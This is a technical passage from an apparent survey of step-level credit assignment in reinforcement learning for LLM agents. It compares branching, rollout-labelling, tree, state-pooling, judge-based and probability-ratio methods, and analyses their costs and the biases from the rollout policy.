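The four siblings in the table scored +1/3, +1/3, +1/3 and −1. If all four paths pass their scores back, the agent's earlier query receives zero credit. If only the main run does, the query receives positive credit when the main run clicked the right color and negative credit when it clicked the wrong one. In both cases, the credit doesn't depend on the quality of the query, because the sibling baseline removes all information about the earlier steps along with their luck.

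Steps after the last branch point on a path get no credit, because the formula adds up scores only from branch points at or after the step. BPO therefore learns about the actions at its branch points and, on average, nothing about the rest. If the agent always types the same bad query with full confidence, the entropy at that step is low, so BPO never branches there, and every path it compares contains the bad query. Giving some steps zero credit may also explain part of the lower variance, since those steps add no noise to the update.

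One experiment appears to contradict this. Success fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points when He and colleagues stopped passing credit back, but removing that credit should do no harm if it is only noise. Chance could explain some of the loss, since they trained only three times per setting. The main run may also differ from its siblings. The text describes it as an ordinary sample from the policy, but a figure caption calls the sampling "greedilyish". If the main run favors the agent's most likely actions, and those succeed more often than the siblings' actions, its scores are positive on average and passing them back reinforces whatever the agent did earlier. Another possible explanation is that the code doesn't follow the formula.

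A simple fix is to keep the sibling scores at branch points and give the other steps an ordinary score based on the whole run. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) does this for coding agents. It selects up to four steps per run, restores the state before each, and has the agent take one different action and continue to the end. The original action's score is the return of its run minus the return of the alternative run. All other steps keep their GRPO score.

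This score differs from the advantage because the alternative must differ from the original action. If the alternative is sampled from the policy with the original action excluded, the expected score is the advantage divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the original action. For an action that the agent takes 80% of the time, the expected score is five times the advantage.

Li and colleagues also state that the score is unbiased only for a step fixed in advance, a limit that applies to BPO too. Both methods choose their steps after seeing the whole run, so the choice can depend on what happened after the action. If runs that go wrong end in many uncertain steps, the methods choose those late steps over early ones, so an early step becomes a branch point more often when its run went well.

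A model with 14 billion parameters solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with this method and 36.7% when trained with GRPO for the same time on the same hardware. A smaller experiment tested whether the gain comes from the comparison or from finding more successful runs. With equal GPU hours, GRPO reached 33.3%, training on the alternative run whenever it beat the original reached 34.4%, and scoring the original action against the alternative reached 36.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the comparison.

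### Branching from the conversation alone

VinePPO, the method for mathematics, only has to restore text. Kazemnejad and colleagues run nine rollouts from every point between two reasoning steps and use the difference between successive averages as the advantage of the step. Each rollout that starts just before a step resamples that step, so it is a sibling of the original. VinePPO uses the rollouts only to estimate values and doesn't train on them. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimated advantage is about 0.24, compared with 0.58 for one of four siblings. VinePPO also estimates the advantage of every step, which takes about 180 extra rollouts for a run of 20 steps, while a BPO tree needs 12.

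PPO normally gets its estimates from a value network, a second model trained to predict the return, while VinePPO gets them from rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested both methods on groups of five possible next steps, using 256 rollouts per step to determine which was best. The value network picked the best step little more often than chance for most of training, while nine rollouts picked it consistently. Each round of training took up to five times as long with VinePPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and twice as long for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one.

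The version of VinePPO that He and colleagues compared with BPO was much weaker than the original. It used eight value rollouts per task for eight runs, or one per run, whereas VinePPO's developers used nine at every step. BPO's lead of 4.2 to 5.2 points is therefore evidence only about small rollout budgets.

*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (CBPO; Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that solve problems with web search and Python. For each problem, CBPO first generates six complete runs, then finds uncertain passages in them and starts up to ten new continuations there. To spread these out, it limits how many can come from one run or one position.

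CBPO avoids BPO's problem with earlier steps. It first scores every run against the average of all runs on the problem, as GRPO does, and then gives a shared beginning the average score of its continuations. Suppose 40% of all runs on a problem succeed, and three of the four continuations from one beginning do. BPO would give that beginning zero on average, while CBPO gives it (0.75 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ +0.7, where 0.49 is the standard deviation of the returns.

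At the branch itself, CBPO measures how much the siblings' results vary and makes the update larger where they vary more, instead of using a sibling baseline. With the published settings, this changes a score by at most 10%. Removing this adjustment lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by about 3 points, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change. Nearly all of the loss came from two competitions with 30 problems each, where the model solved two fewer problems per competition. On the other three benchmarks the loss was 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the evidence for this part of the method is weak.

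The evidence for the whole method is better. With models of two sizes, CBPO beat GRPO by almost 4 points on the mathematics average and almost 8 on the search average. It beat ARPO, an older method that branches after tool results, by about 2 points.

The methods differ in what they restore and in how many rollouts they run for each action they score:

| Method | Returns to the saved point in | Rollouts per scored action |
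|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues (IPR) | environment and conversation | 5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | environment and conversation | 1 |
| He and colleagues (BPO) | environment and conversation | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | environment and conversation | 1 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues (VinePPO) | conversation only | 9 |
| Wang and colleagues (CBPO) | conversation only | 1 |

Restoring only the earlier conversation is enough for a written solution, and for tools that keep no state between calls, such as a search engine or a Python program that starts afresh each time. Applying VinePPO or CBPO to a shop, a database, a code repository or a persistent Python session requires adding snapshots or replay to restore the environment's state.

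## What live rollouts cost and how to run fewer

Labeling a run by rollouts takes far more actions than the run itself. Suppose a run has T steps and each label needs N rollouts. A rollout that starts after step t takes about T − t more actions, if it is as long as the rest of the original run. The last step needs no rollouts, so the total is

extra actions = N × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = N × T(T − 1)/2

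If the program can't restore a state, it has to start over and replay the first t actions before each rollout. The replays add another N × T(T − 1)/2 actions, doubling the total. The table gives the numbers for five rollouts per step.

| Steps in the run | Rollouts | Extra actions with restoring | Extra actions with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 225 | 450 |
| 20 | 95 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 245 | 6,125 | 12,250 |
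| 100 | 495 | 24,750 | 49,500 |

Labeling a 20-step run takes 950 extra actions, enough for 47 complete new runs of the same length. Labeling a run twice as long takes about four times as many extra actions.

Rollouts add noticeable training time even on short tasks. In the WebShop experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the expert's runs have at most 10 turns. Imitation training took 1 hour. ETO, which compares only complete runs, took 2.5 hours, and IPR, which uses five rollouts per labeled action, took 5.3 hours. If the ETO and IPR times include the hour of imitation training that both methods start with, adding step labels nearly tripled the remaining time, from 1.5 to 4.3 hours.

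### Tokens, time, machines and storage

Replayed actions need no model tokens because they are already known, but they take as much environment time as new ones. New actions need both, and on long tasks the tokens add up quickly because the model processes its whole context again at every turn. In *SPROUT*, Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 148 steps and 17 million tokens per attempt on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. If each step were a separate turn, labeling one such run with five rollouts per step would take about 54,000 actions and more than 6 billion tokens, over three times the tokens used for a single attempt at all 113 tasks. Model servers can reduce the repeated processing by keeping the processed context in memory, which works well for rollouts that share the same beginning.

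Environment time includes loading pages, installing packages and running tests, and it can be long even for a single rollout. *SPROUT* allows up to three hours per attempt on DeepSWE. But rollouts don't depend on one another, so with enough machines, labeling a whole run takes only about as long as the longest rollout. Each sandbox in those experiments gets 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, so running all 95 rollouts for a 20-step run at once would require 190 CPUs and 760 GB of memory.

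Storage is usually the smallest problem. The program saves one snapshot per step, however many rollouts start from it, and can delete the snapshot once they finish. Each rollout also needs space for its own changes while it runs.

### Labeling only some steps

For a failed run, it may be enough to know where it went wrong. OmegaPRM, a labeling method for mathematics, finds the first error in a solution by binary search. If the shopping agent makes a fatal mistake at step 17 of 20, the search runs like this:

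1. Start rollouts after step 10. Some succeed, so the mistake comes later.
2. Start rollouts after step 15. Some succeed again.
3. Start rollouts after step 17. All fail, so the mistake is step 16 or 17.
4. Start rollouts after step 16. Some succeed, so the mistake is step 17.

With five rollouts each time, this takes 110 actions instead of 950, but it labels only four steps and can't describe a run with several separate mistakes.

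The search also relies on mistakes being final, but agents often recover. In the earlier example, the shopping agent still succeeded in 2 of 8 rollouts after clicking the wrong color. If the true success rate after that click is 25%, five rollouts would all fail only 24% of the time, so the search would usually look for the mistake after the click.

One could instead search for the step after which fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. But each test discards part of the run, so later tests can't correct a wrong decision. Suppose the true success rate is 0.7 up to the click at step 17 and 0.25 after it. With five rollouts per test, the search finds that step only about 53% of the time. With 25 rollouts per test, it finds the step about 95% of the time and takes 550 actions, still fewer than labeling every step with five rollouts.

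Another option is to label only the steps where the agent was uncertain, as Branching Policy Optimization does when it chooses branch points. Measuring uncertainty takes almost no compute, but this method skips mistakes the agent made confidently. How well it works seems to depend on the task. On DeepSWE, as mentioned earlier, uncertainty-based branching did no better than four fresh attempts. But on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 coding tasks, where one attempt takes only about 22 steps, *SPROUT* found that branching solved 76.4% and fresh attempts 66.3%, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Branching also used about a third as many tokens.

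A language model can also read the failed run and flag suspicious steps. Running five rollouts before and five after each of three suspected steps takes 30 rollouts instead of 95. The labels miss any mistake the model overlooked.

### Sharing rollouts in a tree

In a tree, each result counts for every step on the path that led to it. Suppose the agent takes five steps, and the program then makes two copies of the state and continues both. It doubles the number of copies again after steps 10 and 15. The tree ends in eight results and takes 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 actions, while eight separate 20-step runs take 160. Each step's label is the average of the results that follow it. This average includes eight results for each of steps 1 to 5, four for steps 6 to 10, two for steps 11 to 15, and one for steps 16 to 20.

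Labels near the end are therefore very noisy. Early labels are also less precise than labels from eight independent rollouts, because the paths share many of their steps. If success depends only on what happens in steps 6 to 10, the eight results contain two independent observations.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, use a scorer to decide which branches of the rollout tree to extend. For software tasks, their method, PATR, starts four runs and scores the unfinished ones every 13 steps. It then makes two copies of each of the two best runs and continues them. It stops any run that scores more than 0.5 below the median or repeats the same action six times. The scorer is either an existing process reward model or a language model acting as judge. Its scores affect only the shape of the tree, and training still uses the final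 results.

A 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training with PATR and 22.2% after training with GRPO. A tree with randomly chosen branches reached 24.8%, so about half of the gain came from the tree alone. The other half could be chance, because with one attempt at each of 500 tasks, each rate has a standard error of almost 2 points. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the scorer clearly helped a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 75.8% with PATR and 56.3% with random branches. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 74.3% with PATR and 72.7% with random branches.

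A tree like this gives biased labels if we weight every result equally. Suppose two branches leave a state, and their true success rates are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. If the scorer expands the better branch into four continuations and leaves the other with one, the expected average of the five results is 0.68. Averaging within each branch first avoids this error. However, branches that the program stops early still count as failures, even though some might have recovered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate scorer may cut off useful branches, and that theirs may favor actions with longer responses.

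### Pooling runs that reach the same state

Complete attempts at the same task sometimes reach the same state without being restored to it. Choudhury's pooled labels, described earlier, use this overlap and so don't require restoring states. Choudhury preferred pooling to tree search because separate attempts can all run in parallel, while attempts in a tree search have to wait for one another.

The method treats the whole history of observations and actions as the state, so two attempts share a state only if everything up to that point has been identical. Suppose that at every step an attempt has a 70% chance of taking the most common action. Of the 47 fresh attempts that could be run with 950 actions, about 16 would still match after three steps, but only about one after ten. Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts per round of training in ALFWorld, which has 3,257 training games. If the attempts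 were spread evenly, each game had about three, so even the first action's label averaged no more than about three results.

*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) finds more matches by replacing the history with a short signature. For a coding agent, the signature lists each file with the parts the agent has read, a code for each edit it has made, and counts of passed and failed tests. Two runs therefore match if they differ only in the order they opened files or in whether they read them with the editor or the shell command `cat`.

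The score of an action is the average return after that action minus the average return of all visits to the state. With eight runs per task, most states occur in only one run. Both averages then equal that run's return, so the score is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the state's average with the success rate of the whole group, p, as if there had been two more visits with that result. For a state with a single visit and return G, the score becomes

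G − (G + 2p)/3 = (2/3)(G − p)

This is the run's result compared with the group average, scaled down by a third. So in most states the method still assigns credit to whole runs, much as GRPO does.

A 30-billion-parameter model solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified after GRPO training. Adding small fixed rewards for valid actions and for running tests raised this to 50.4%, and matching states raised it to 52.2%. Matching added nine tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Without the mixing, the model solved 49.7%.

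Two different states can also share a signature, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The average then combines results from states with different chances of success, and collecting more runs doesn't correct the resulting bias. Coarser signatures produce more matches but also more errors of this kind.

### Reusing tool results

Rollouts that start from the same state often begin with the same command, such as running the tests. A cache can store the result and return it the next time the agent issues that command in the same state. Caching saves environment time but no model tokens, because the agent still writes every action. It is safe only if the states are identical and the result doesn't depend on outside services, the time or chance.

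In the search for reusable states mentioned earlier, *SPROUT* also tested TVCache (2026), a cache that compares the sequence of tool calls. The table gives the full results for the 248 runs, which came from two models:

| Method | Runs with a reusable state | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| identical history | 2 | under 0.001 ms |
| TVCache | 8 | 0.002 ms |
| *SPROUT*'s summary of file changes | 35 | 0.2 ms |
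| comparing all files in the workspace | 91 | 79 ms |

All eight matches for TVCache came from one of the two models. Small differences in how an agent writes a long shell command are enough to prevent a match. Label rollouts should match more often than these runs did, since they start from one state and use the same agent. *SPROUT* rejects the full comparison because reading gigabytes of files after every step would overload the processors and disks when hundreds of sandboxes run at once. For a smaller labeling job, 79 milliseconds is a short delay if a match saves minutes of rebuilding and testing.

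### Resuming failed runs

*SPROUT* itself returns to saved states to find successful runs, not to label steps. GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, and long tasks produce many such groups. Starting again from the beginning repeats hours of setup and may repeat the mistake as well. *SPROUT* works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the system saves the files and the agent context after every turn.
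2. If the attempt fails, the same model reads all of it together with diagnostics from the outcome check, such as the failing tests. It explains the failure and suggests up to four turns to resume from.
3. In a separate reviewer role, the model chooses the restart points and writes a new first turn for each, including its tool calls.
4. The system restores each state and executes the new turn. The agent then continues without further help.
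5. If all four branches fail, the model reads those failures too and plans three more.

The restart point can come after the first mistake, as long as it comes before the decisive error. The model is instructed to prefer late points, which preserve more of the earlier work. The advice is written as a turn in the agent's own voice because a message from outside worked less well. The agent often recited such a message or quoted test names it couldn't otherwise have known.

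The table shows results on DeepSWE.

| Model | One attempt | Four fresh attempts | *SPROUT* | *SPROUT*'s tokens, relative to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |

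The fresh attempts had no access to the diagnostics, so these are not results for an unassisted agent. Two further tests with GPT-5.6 Luna show how much the help mattered. The first attempt had solved 52 of the 113 tasks (46.0%). The rate rose to 49.6% when the agent resumed from the chosen points without a prepared first turn, and to 53.1% when the model planning the branches knew only that the attempts had failed. Both rates are far below the 68.1% for four fresh attempts.

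These tests probably exaggerate how much the prepared turn helps. The full method ran 325 branches, while the version without a prepared turn ran 183, three for each of the 61 failed tasks. Failing searches should run more branches than successful ones, so the weaker version was apparently allowed fewer attempts. Still, its 183 branches solved only 4 of the 61 tasks. Step labels have to come from unassisted continuations like these, so on tasks this hard, most labels late in a failed run would be zero.

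Several rounds with few branches worked better than one round with many:

| Rounds × branches per round | Tasks solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 76.1% | 745 million |
| 2 × 4 | 85.8% | 674 million |
| 4 × 2 | 89.4% | 567 million |
| 8 × 1 | 91.2% | 526 million |

A single branch raised the rate from 46.0% to 68.1%, but 32 branches in one round reached only 77.9%. Each new round gives the model another failure to learn from. The difference in tokens is less certain, because the figure for 1 × 8 includes the tokens used to plan the 32 branches from which the researchers picked eight. More rounds also take longer if machines are plentiful, since each round must wait for the previous one.

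For training, each group consists of two fresh attempts and three branches from each. Training Qwen3.8-27B this way took 2.28 hours per step, compared with 3.77 hours for GRPO with eight fresh attempts. That is 60% of the GRPO time, which is about what one would expect. If the six branches start halfway through on average, the group takes as much work as five full attempts, or 63% of eight.

On SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, training with *SPROUT* raised the success rate from 62.7% to 84.3%, while GRPO raised it to 74.5%. On DeepSWE, *SPROUT* raised it from 37.2% to 40.7%, while GRPO lowered it to 33.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, *SPROUT* raised it from 49.4% to 64.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 39.3%. Much of *SPROUT*'s lead on the last two benchmarks therefore comes from GRPO making the model worse.

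Most of these branches couldn't also serve as label rollouts. When both fresh attempts fail, the model writes each branch's first turn after a review of the failing tests, so the branches' success rate doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds without that help. When at least one fresh attempt succeeds, each attempt's three branches start from a single state without help. Their average outcome is an ordinary label with N = 3, except that keeping the first three of four to finish biases it toward fast rollouts.

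### Learning from complete runs only

The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues uses no rollouts from the middle of a run. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each task, and a process reward model learns to predict the value of every step in them. Its training target for a step combines the run's final result with the model's own current predictions, an approach known as temporal-difference learning. Without discounting, their formulas simplify to

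target for step t = (1 − λ)(M_t + λM_{t+1} + … + λ^{T−t−1}M_{T−1}) + λ^{T−t}R

Here M_t is the model's current prediction for step t, R is the result of the run, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, every step gets the run's result as its target. Lower values give more weight to the predictions, which are less noisy than a single run's result because the model has learned them from many runs. But the predictions are wrong at first, and their errors pass into the targets. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives the result a weight of 77% in the target for the first of six steps, but only 38% for the first of twenty.

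The model is also trained to match the difference between successive steps' targets, which estimates the advantage. Removing this part of the training lowered performance on the agent tasks.

Xi and colleagues compared these targets with rollout labels by training a process reward model on each. They used each model to pick the best of 64 attempts and to guide a beam search that kept the eight most promising partial runs and tried eight actions from each. BabyAI is a text-based grid world.

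| Task | Training targets | Relative tokens | Best of 64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | rollout labels | 1.9 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | temporal difference | 1.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | rollout labels | 2.8 | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| BabyAI | temporal difference | 1.0 | 94.4 | 89.8 |

The formula explains the token counts. To produce the rollout labels, the researchers started 16 rollouts after each step of one run per task. For a run of T steps, this takes about (T − 1)/2 times as many actions as 16 complete runs, so the ratios of 1.9 and 2.8 correspond to runs of about five and seven steps. The ratio would be 9.5 for a run of 20 steps, so the saving should be much larger on long tasks.

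The scores are weaker evidence against rollout labels. The researchers used hard labels, which are poor estimates of the chance of success, especially with as many as 16 rollouts. The rollout labels also covered only one run per task, while the other model learned from the steps of 16 runs per task. With about 100 test tasks, the gaps in the best-of-64 column amount to one or two tasks. A fairer comparison would use soft labels and spread the same tokens over more runs.

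Copying each run's result onto its steps needs no extra rollouts either, and AgentPRM's advantage over this method is clearer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, beam search on WebShop reached 54.5% with a scorer trained on copied results and 76.0% with AgentPRM. On BabyAI the two were almost equal, at 89.1 and 89.8. The paper's summary also describes AgentPRM as over eight times as compute-efficient as other scorers, but this refers to the number of attempts it needs at test time, not the compute needed to produce labels. Beam search also needs an environment that can return to earlier states, so a scorer trained without restoring states may still need such an environment when it is used.

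### Judging actions without executing them

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on live websites, where label rollouts would be impractical. The agent first attempts 256 tasks, and the program records the state at each step. Training then uses these records without the browser. For each recorded state, the agent proposes several actions, and a vision-language model judges each as useful or not. The model receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and a screenshot marked where the agent would click. GRPO then compares the proposals for each state. The cycle runs ten times.

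A judge can compare sibling actions without snapshots or new environment actions, but it has no access to the next page. It can recognize a click on the wrong color, but not that the right color is sold out or that a coupon has expired. Its verdict measures whether an action looks sensible, which may differ from how often the task succeeds afterward.

The table gives success rates for an agent with 4 billion parameters. The rule-based method rewards an action only if it matches the one taken in a successful run.

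| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| imitating its own successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| rule-based rewards | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

Much of the gain on WebVoyager seems to come from also using failed runs, which the other methods discard. When He and colleagues restricted all methods to pages from successful runs, the success rate was 36.6% with the judge's rewards and 34.7% with the rules. A judge of the same size as the agent did about as well as the stronger GPT-5-mini (36.8%), although it approved over 70% of the proposals and GPT-5-mini approved about half. GRPO uses only the differences in reward between proposals for the same page, so a judge that is too lenient overall can still be useful if it ranks them correctly.

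### Scores from the model's own probabilities

The cheapest substitute needs neither a judge nor a trained scorer. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare how likely an action is under a model that has been through reinforcement learning and under a reference model, usually an earlier version of it. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the reference. Under such a penalty, the best possible policy π satisfies

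π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − V(s) = β × log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The left side is the advantage. If the reference model clicks the right color with probability 0.3 and the trained model does so with probability 0.6, the click scores +0.69β. A click on a wrong color whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1 scores −1.10β. Computing the score requires only a forward pass of each model over the recorded run.

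The formula is exact only if training has reached the best possible policy, which is hard to check for a public model. Q and V also include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they depend on the rewards used to train that model, which may have had little to do with shopping. The score can therefore rank actions, but it isn't a success rate.

Oh and colleagues used it to pick one of eight attempts on four sets of agent tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, the picked attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, against 54.7% for a random pick and 67.5% for a perfect pick. The gain was largest on WebShop, where the success rate rose from 26.4% to 42.0%. On AgentDojo, another set of tool-using tasks, the picked attempts did worse than a single attempt at temperature zero. The researchers chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each task, which makes the results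 somewhat optimistic, but they report that one fixed choice still beat the other methods.

How well a score picks whole attempts is only indirect evidence of how well it judges single steps. A direct test used the lowest-scoring step to guess where a multi-agent system had made its decisive error. On one of two sets of runs, this did nearly as well as a method trained to find such errors, but the task was hard for every method.

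The choice of reference model also matters, and developers seldom publish the exact one. Oh and colleagues trained their own agent on two puzzle games so that they knew the true reference, then used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work, scoring with the true reference led to a successful attempt every time, while scoring with a public base model was only 4.1 points better than a random pick. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works only 80% of the time, both references helped about equally and stayed far below a perfect pick, which the researchers attribute to the random moves.

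## How a weak rollout policy biases the labels

Even with perfect snapshots and thousands of rollouts, a label describes only the agent that ran the rollouts. Let p be that agent's true success rate after a step, and q the success rate of a better agent after the same step. The average of N rollouts is an unbiased estimate of p. As an estimate of q, it is off by p − q on average, however large N is. Its mean squared error is

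p(1 − p)/N + (p − q)²

More rollouts shrink only the first term, the sampling error. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.95, the typical error is 0.77 with five rollouts and still 0.75 with a thousand.

A weak rollout policy lowers some labels more than others. This does more harm than lowering them all equally, which would have little effect because training mostly compares actions with one another. When the rollout policy can't finish a task, good steps get labels of zero. Suppose the shopping agent has found the right shoe but must still work out the shipping cost in another currency, which it manages 2% of the time. If we run eight rollouts after the correct click, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail and the click gets the same label as a click on the wrong shoe.

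The bias can also reverse a ranking of actions. If the rollout policy is good at one way of doing the task and bad at another, it may succeed more often after the action that a better agent would avoid.

A strong rollout policy can hide mistakes. If it checks every order before paying, it will notice the wrong color and correct it nearly every time. The label then barely drops at the wrong click, even though the agent that made the mistake might have corrected it in only 2 of 8 attempts.

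The rollout policy matters most for early steps, when it still has most of the task to do. Suppose a weak agent makes a fatal mistake at 5% of steps and a strong one at 1%. With 19 steps left, the weak agent succeeds 38% of the time and the strong one 83%. With two steps left, they succeed 90% and 98% of the time. An experiment in mathematics fits this pattern. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a scorer trained on whether steps are correct with one trained to predict eventual success. The scorer trained on correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the other was better late.

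### A reversed ranking

Suppose a store lists several hundred shoes, and the shopping agent can either open an advanced search form or scroll through the list. The table gives the true success rates of two agents after each action.

| Action | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| opens the advanced search form | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| scrolls through the list | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The weak agent often sets the filters wrongly and gets an empty page. If it runs five rollouts after each action, scrolling gets the higher label 76% of the time and the form 8%. With 20 rollouts each, scrolling gets the higher label about 97% of the time. More rollouts therefore make the labels rank scrolling above the form more consistently, even though the form is the better action for the strong agent.

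The labels rank the steps correctly for the current weak agent, because it succeeds more often by scrolling. They mislead only if we use them to train a stronger agent or to decide what the weak agent should learn to do.

Hard labels reduce this bias but don't remove it. One success proves that the task is still possible, whichever agent achieved it, while a failure may only show that the agent is weak. With 20 rollouts, the form gets a hard label of 1 about 99% of the time, and scrolling almost always does. The labels then no longer favor scrolling, but they only rate the two actions as equal.

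### Why an agent's own rollouts can still guide training

A standard result in reinforcement learning addresses this objection. If we know Q(s,a) exactly for the current policy and change the policy to always choose the action with the highest value, the new policy is never worse than the old one.

To see why, first change only the current choice and let the agent continue as before. Its chance of success was an average over its possible actions, and the highest of several values is at least as large as their average. The same argument applies to the next choice, and to each one after that. Therefore

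V_old(s) ≤ highest Q_old(s,a) ≤ V_new(s)

If the weak agent opens the form half the time and scrolls half the time, it succeeds 35% of the time. The labels from its own rollouts rate scrolling higher, and always scrolling raises its success rate to 50%, even though a strong agent would open the form.

Repeated rounds of labeling and training can also lead the agent to the better route. Labels for the steps inside the form show which ways of setting the filters work. As the agent learns from them, it succeeds more often after opening the form, and new rollouts eventually give opening the form the higher label. This works only if the agent still opens the form often enough to practice using it. If training has already taught it to scroll every time, no new runs include the form, and the ranking stays reversed.

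The labels therefore have to be renewed as the agent changes. He and colleagues' Branching Policy Optimization renews them by running new sibling rollouts with the current policy, and VinePPO also renews labels for mathematics problems.

The guarantee no longer holds when the values are noisy. Suppose an agent faces the earlier pair of actions, with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and already chooses the better one 90% of the time, so its success rate is 0.59. If it switches to whichever action has the higher label from five rollouts, with ties broken at random, it chooses the better action only about 62% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.56. Training methods reduce this risk by making small updates and averaging over many states.

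The guarantee is also weaker when the labels come from an earlier version of the agent. In IPR, Xiong and colleagues retrain the agent for several rounds but always take the labels from the first agent. Choosing actions by the first agent's values is guaranteed to do at least as well as that agent, but not as well as the current one. Outdated labels may therefore have contributed to the drop in the WebShop score in the fifth round, which the researchers suggest was caused by overfitting.

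Rollouts from a different agent cause the same problem. If the weak agent follows the strong agent's labels and opens the form, it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 50%. Those labels show which skills would be worth learning, but following them can lower the agent's success rate until it has learned those skills.

### How accurate the labels were in WebShop

The closest test on agents is the WebShop check described earlier, in which up to 82% of action pairs were ranked the same way by label and by page score. The page score is a useful standard because it doesn't depend on the rollout policy. On a page of search results, it is the score of the best product listed. On a product page, it is the score the product would earn with the best choice of options, and on the order page, it is the score of the product as selected. It therefore approximates how well a perfect shopper could do from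 that page without going back.

Both the model that ran the rollouts and the number of rollouts affected the agreement. With the same number of rollouts, Llama-2-13B produced the most accurate labels. It also had the highest average reward on the shopping task after imitation training, at 62.2 compared with 60.2 for Llama-2-7B. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can produce better labels. That is plausible, but these models were so close in skill that we can learn little from the test about much weaker or stronger rollout policies.

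The test also couldn't detect the kind of reversal in the example, because IPR discards such pairs before the check. If the expert opens a form that the rollout policy can't use, the expert's action gets the lower label, and the pair is dropped. A rule that always preferred the expert's action would order all the remaining pairs as the labels do, so it would also reach 82%. The figure therefore measures how well the labels identify steps where the agent did worse than the expert, and the accuracy for two arbitrary actions could be lower.

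### Evidence from mathematics

Researchers have studied this bias in more detail in mathematics, where they can compare rollout labels with human judgments of each step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ProcessBench, 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each ran eight rollouts per step, and the first step with no successful rollout counted as the predicted error. Each model also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning, which gave a measure of its skill on that problem.

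When a model rarely solved a problem, it tended to place the error too early, because it failed even after correct steps. The opposite mistake, placing the error too late, depended more on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made it most often on problems it usually solved, as one would expect from a model that can recover from a wrong step. For the Llama models, the mistake was spread more evenly. Overall, Llama-3.1-8B mislabeled 56.2% of the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B mislabeled 51.8%.

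In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a larger rollout policy did not fix this bias. They compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels for individual steps, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%. Two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, tied at 67%, while a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%. Skill in the subject may therefore matter more than size, but even the two mathematics models mislabeled about a third of the steps.

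In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group (2025) measured the effect on process reward models. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and a third on about 264,000 human-labeled examples from OpenAI's collection. The table shows how well each model found the first error in ProcessBench. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

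| Source of labels | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| language model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| people | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on the easiest problems and by far the worst on the hardest. On Omni-MATH, the process reward model trained on rollout labels classified 54.4% of the correct solutions as correct, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on human labels. We would expect this if the rollout policy had often failed after correct steps on hard problems, and the process reward model had learned to classify such steps as errors.

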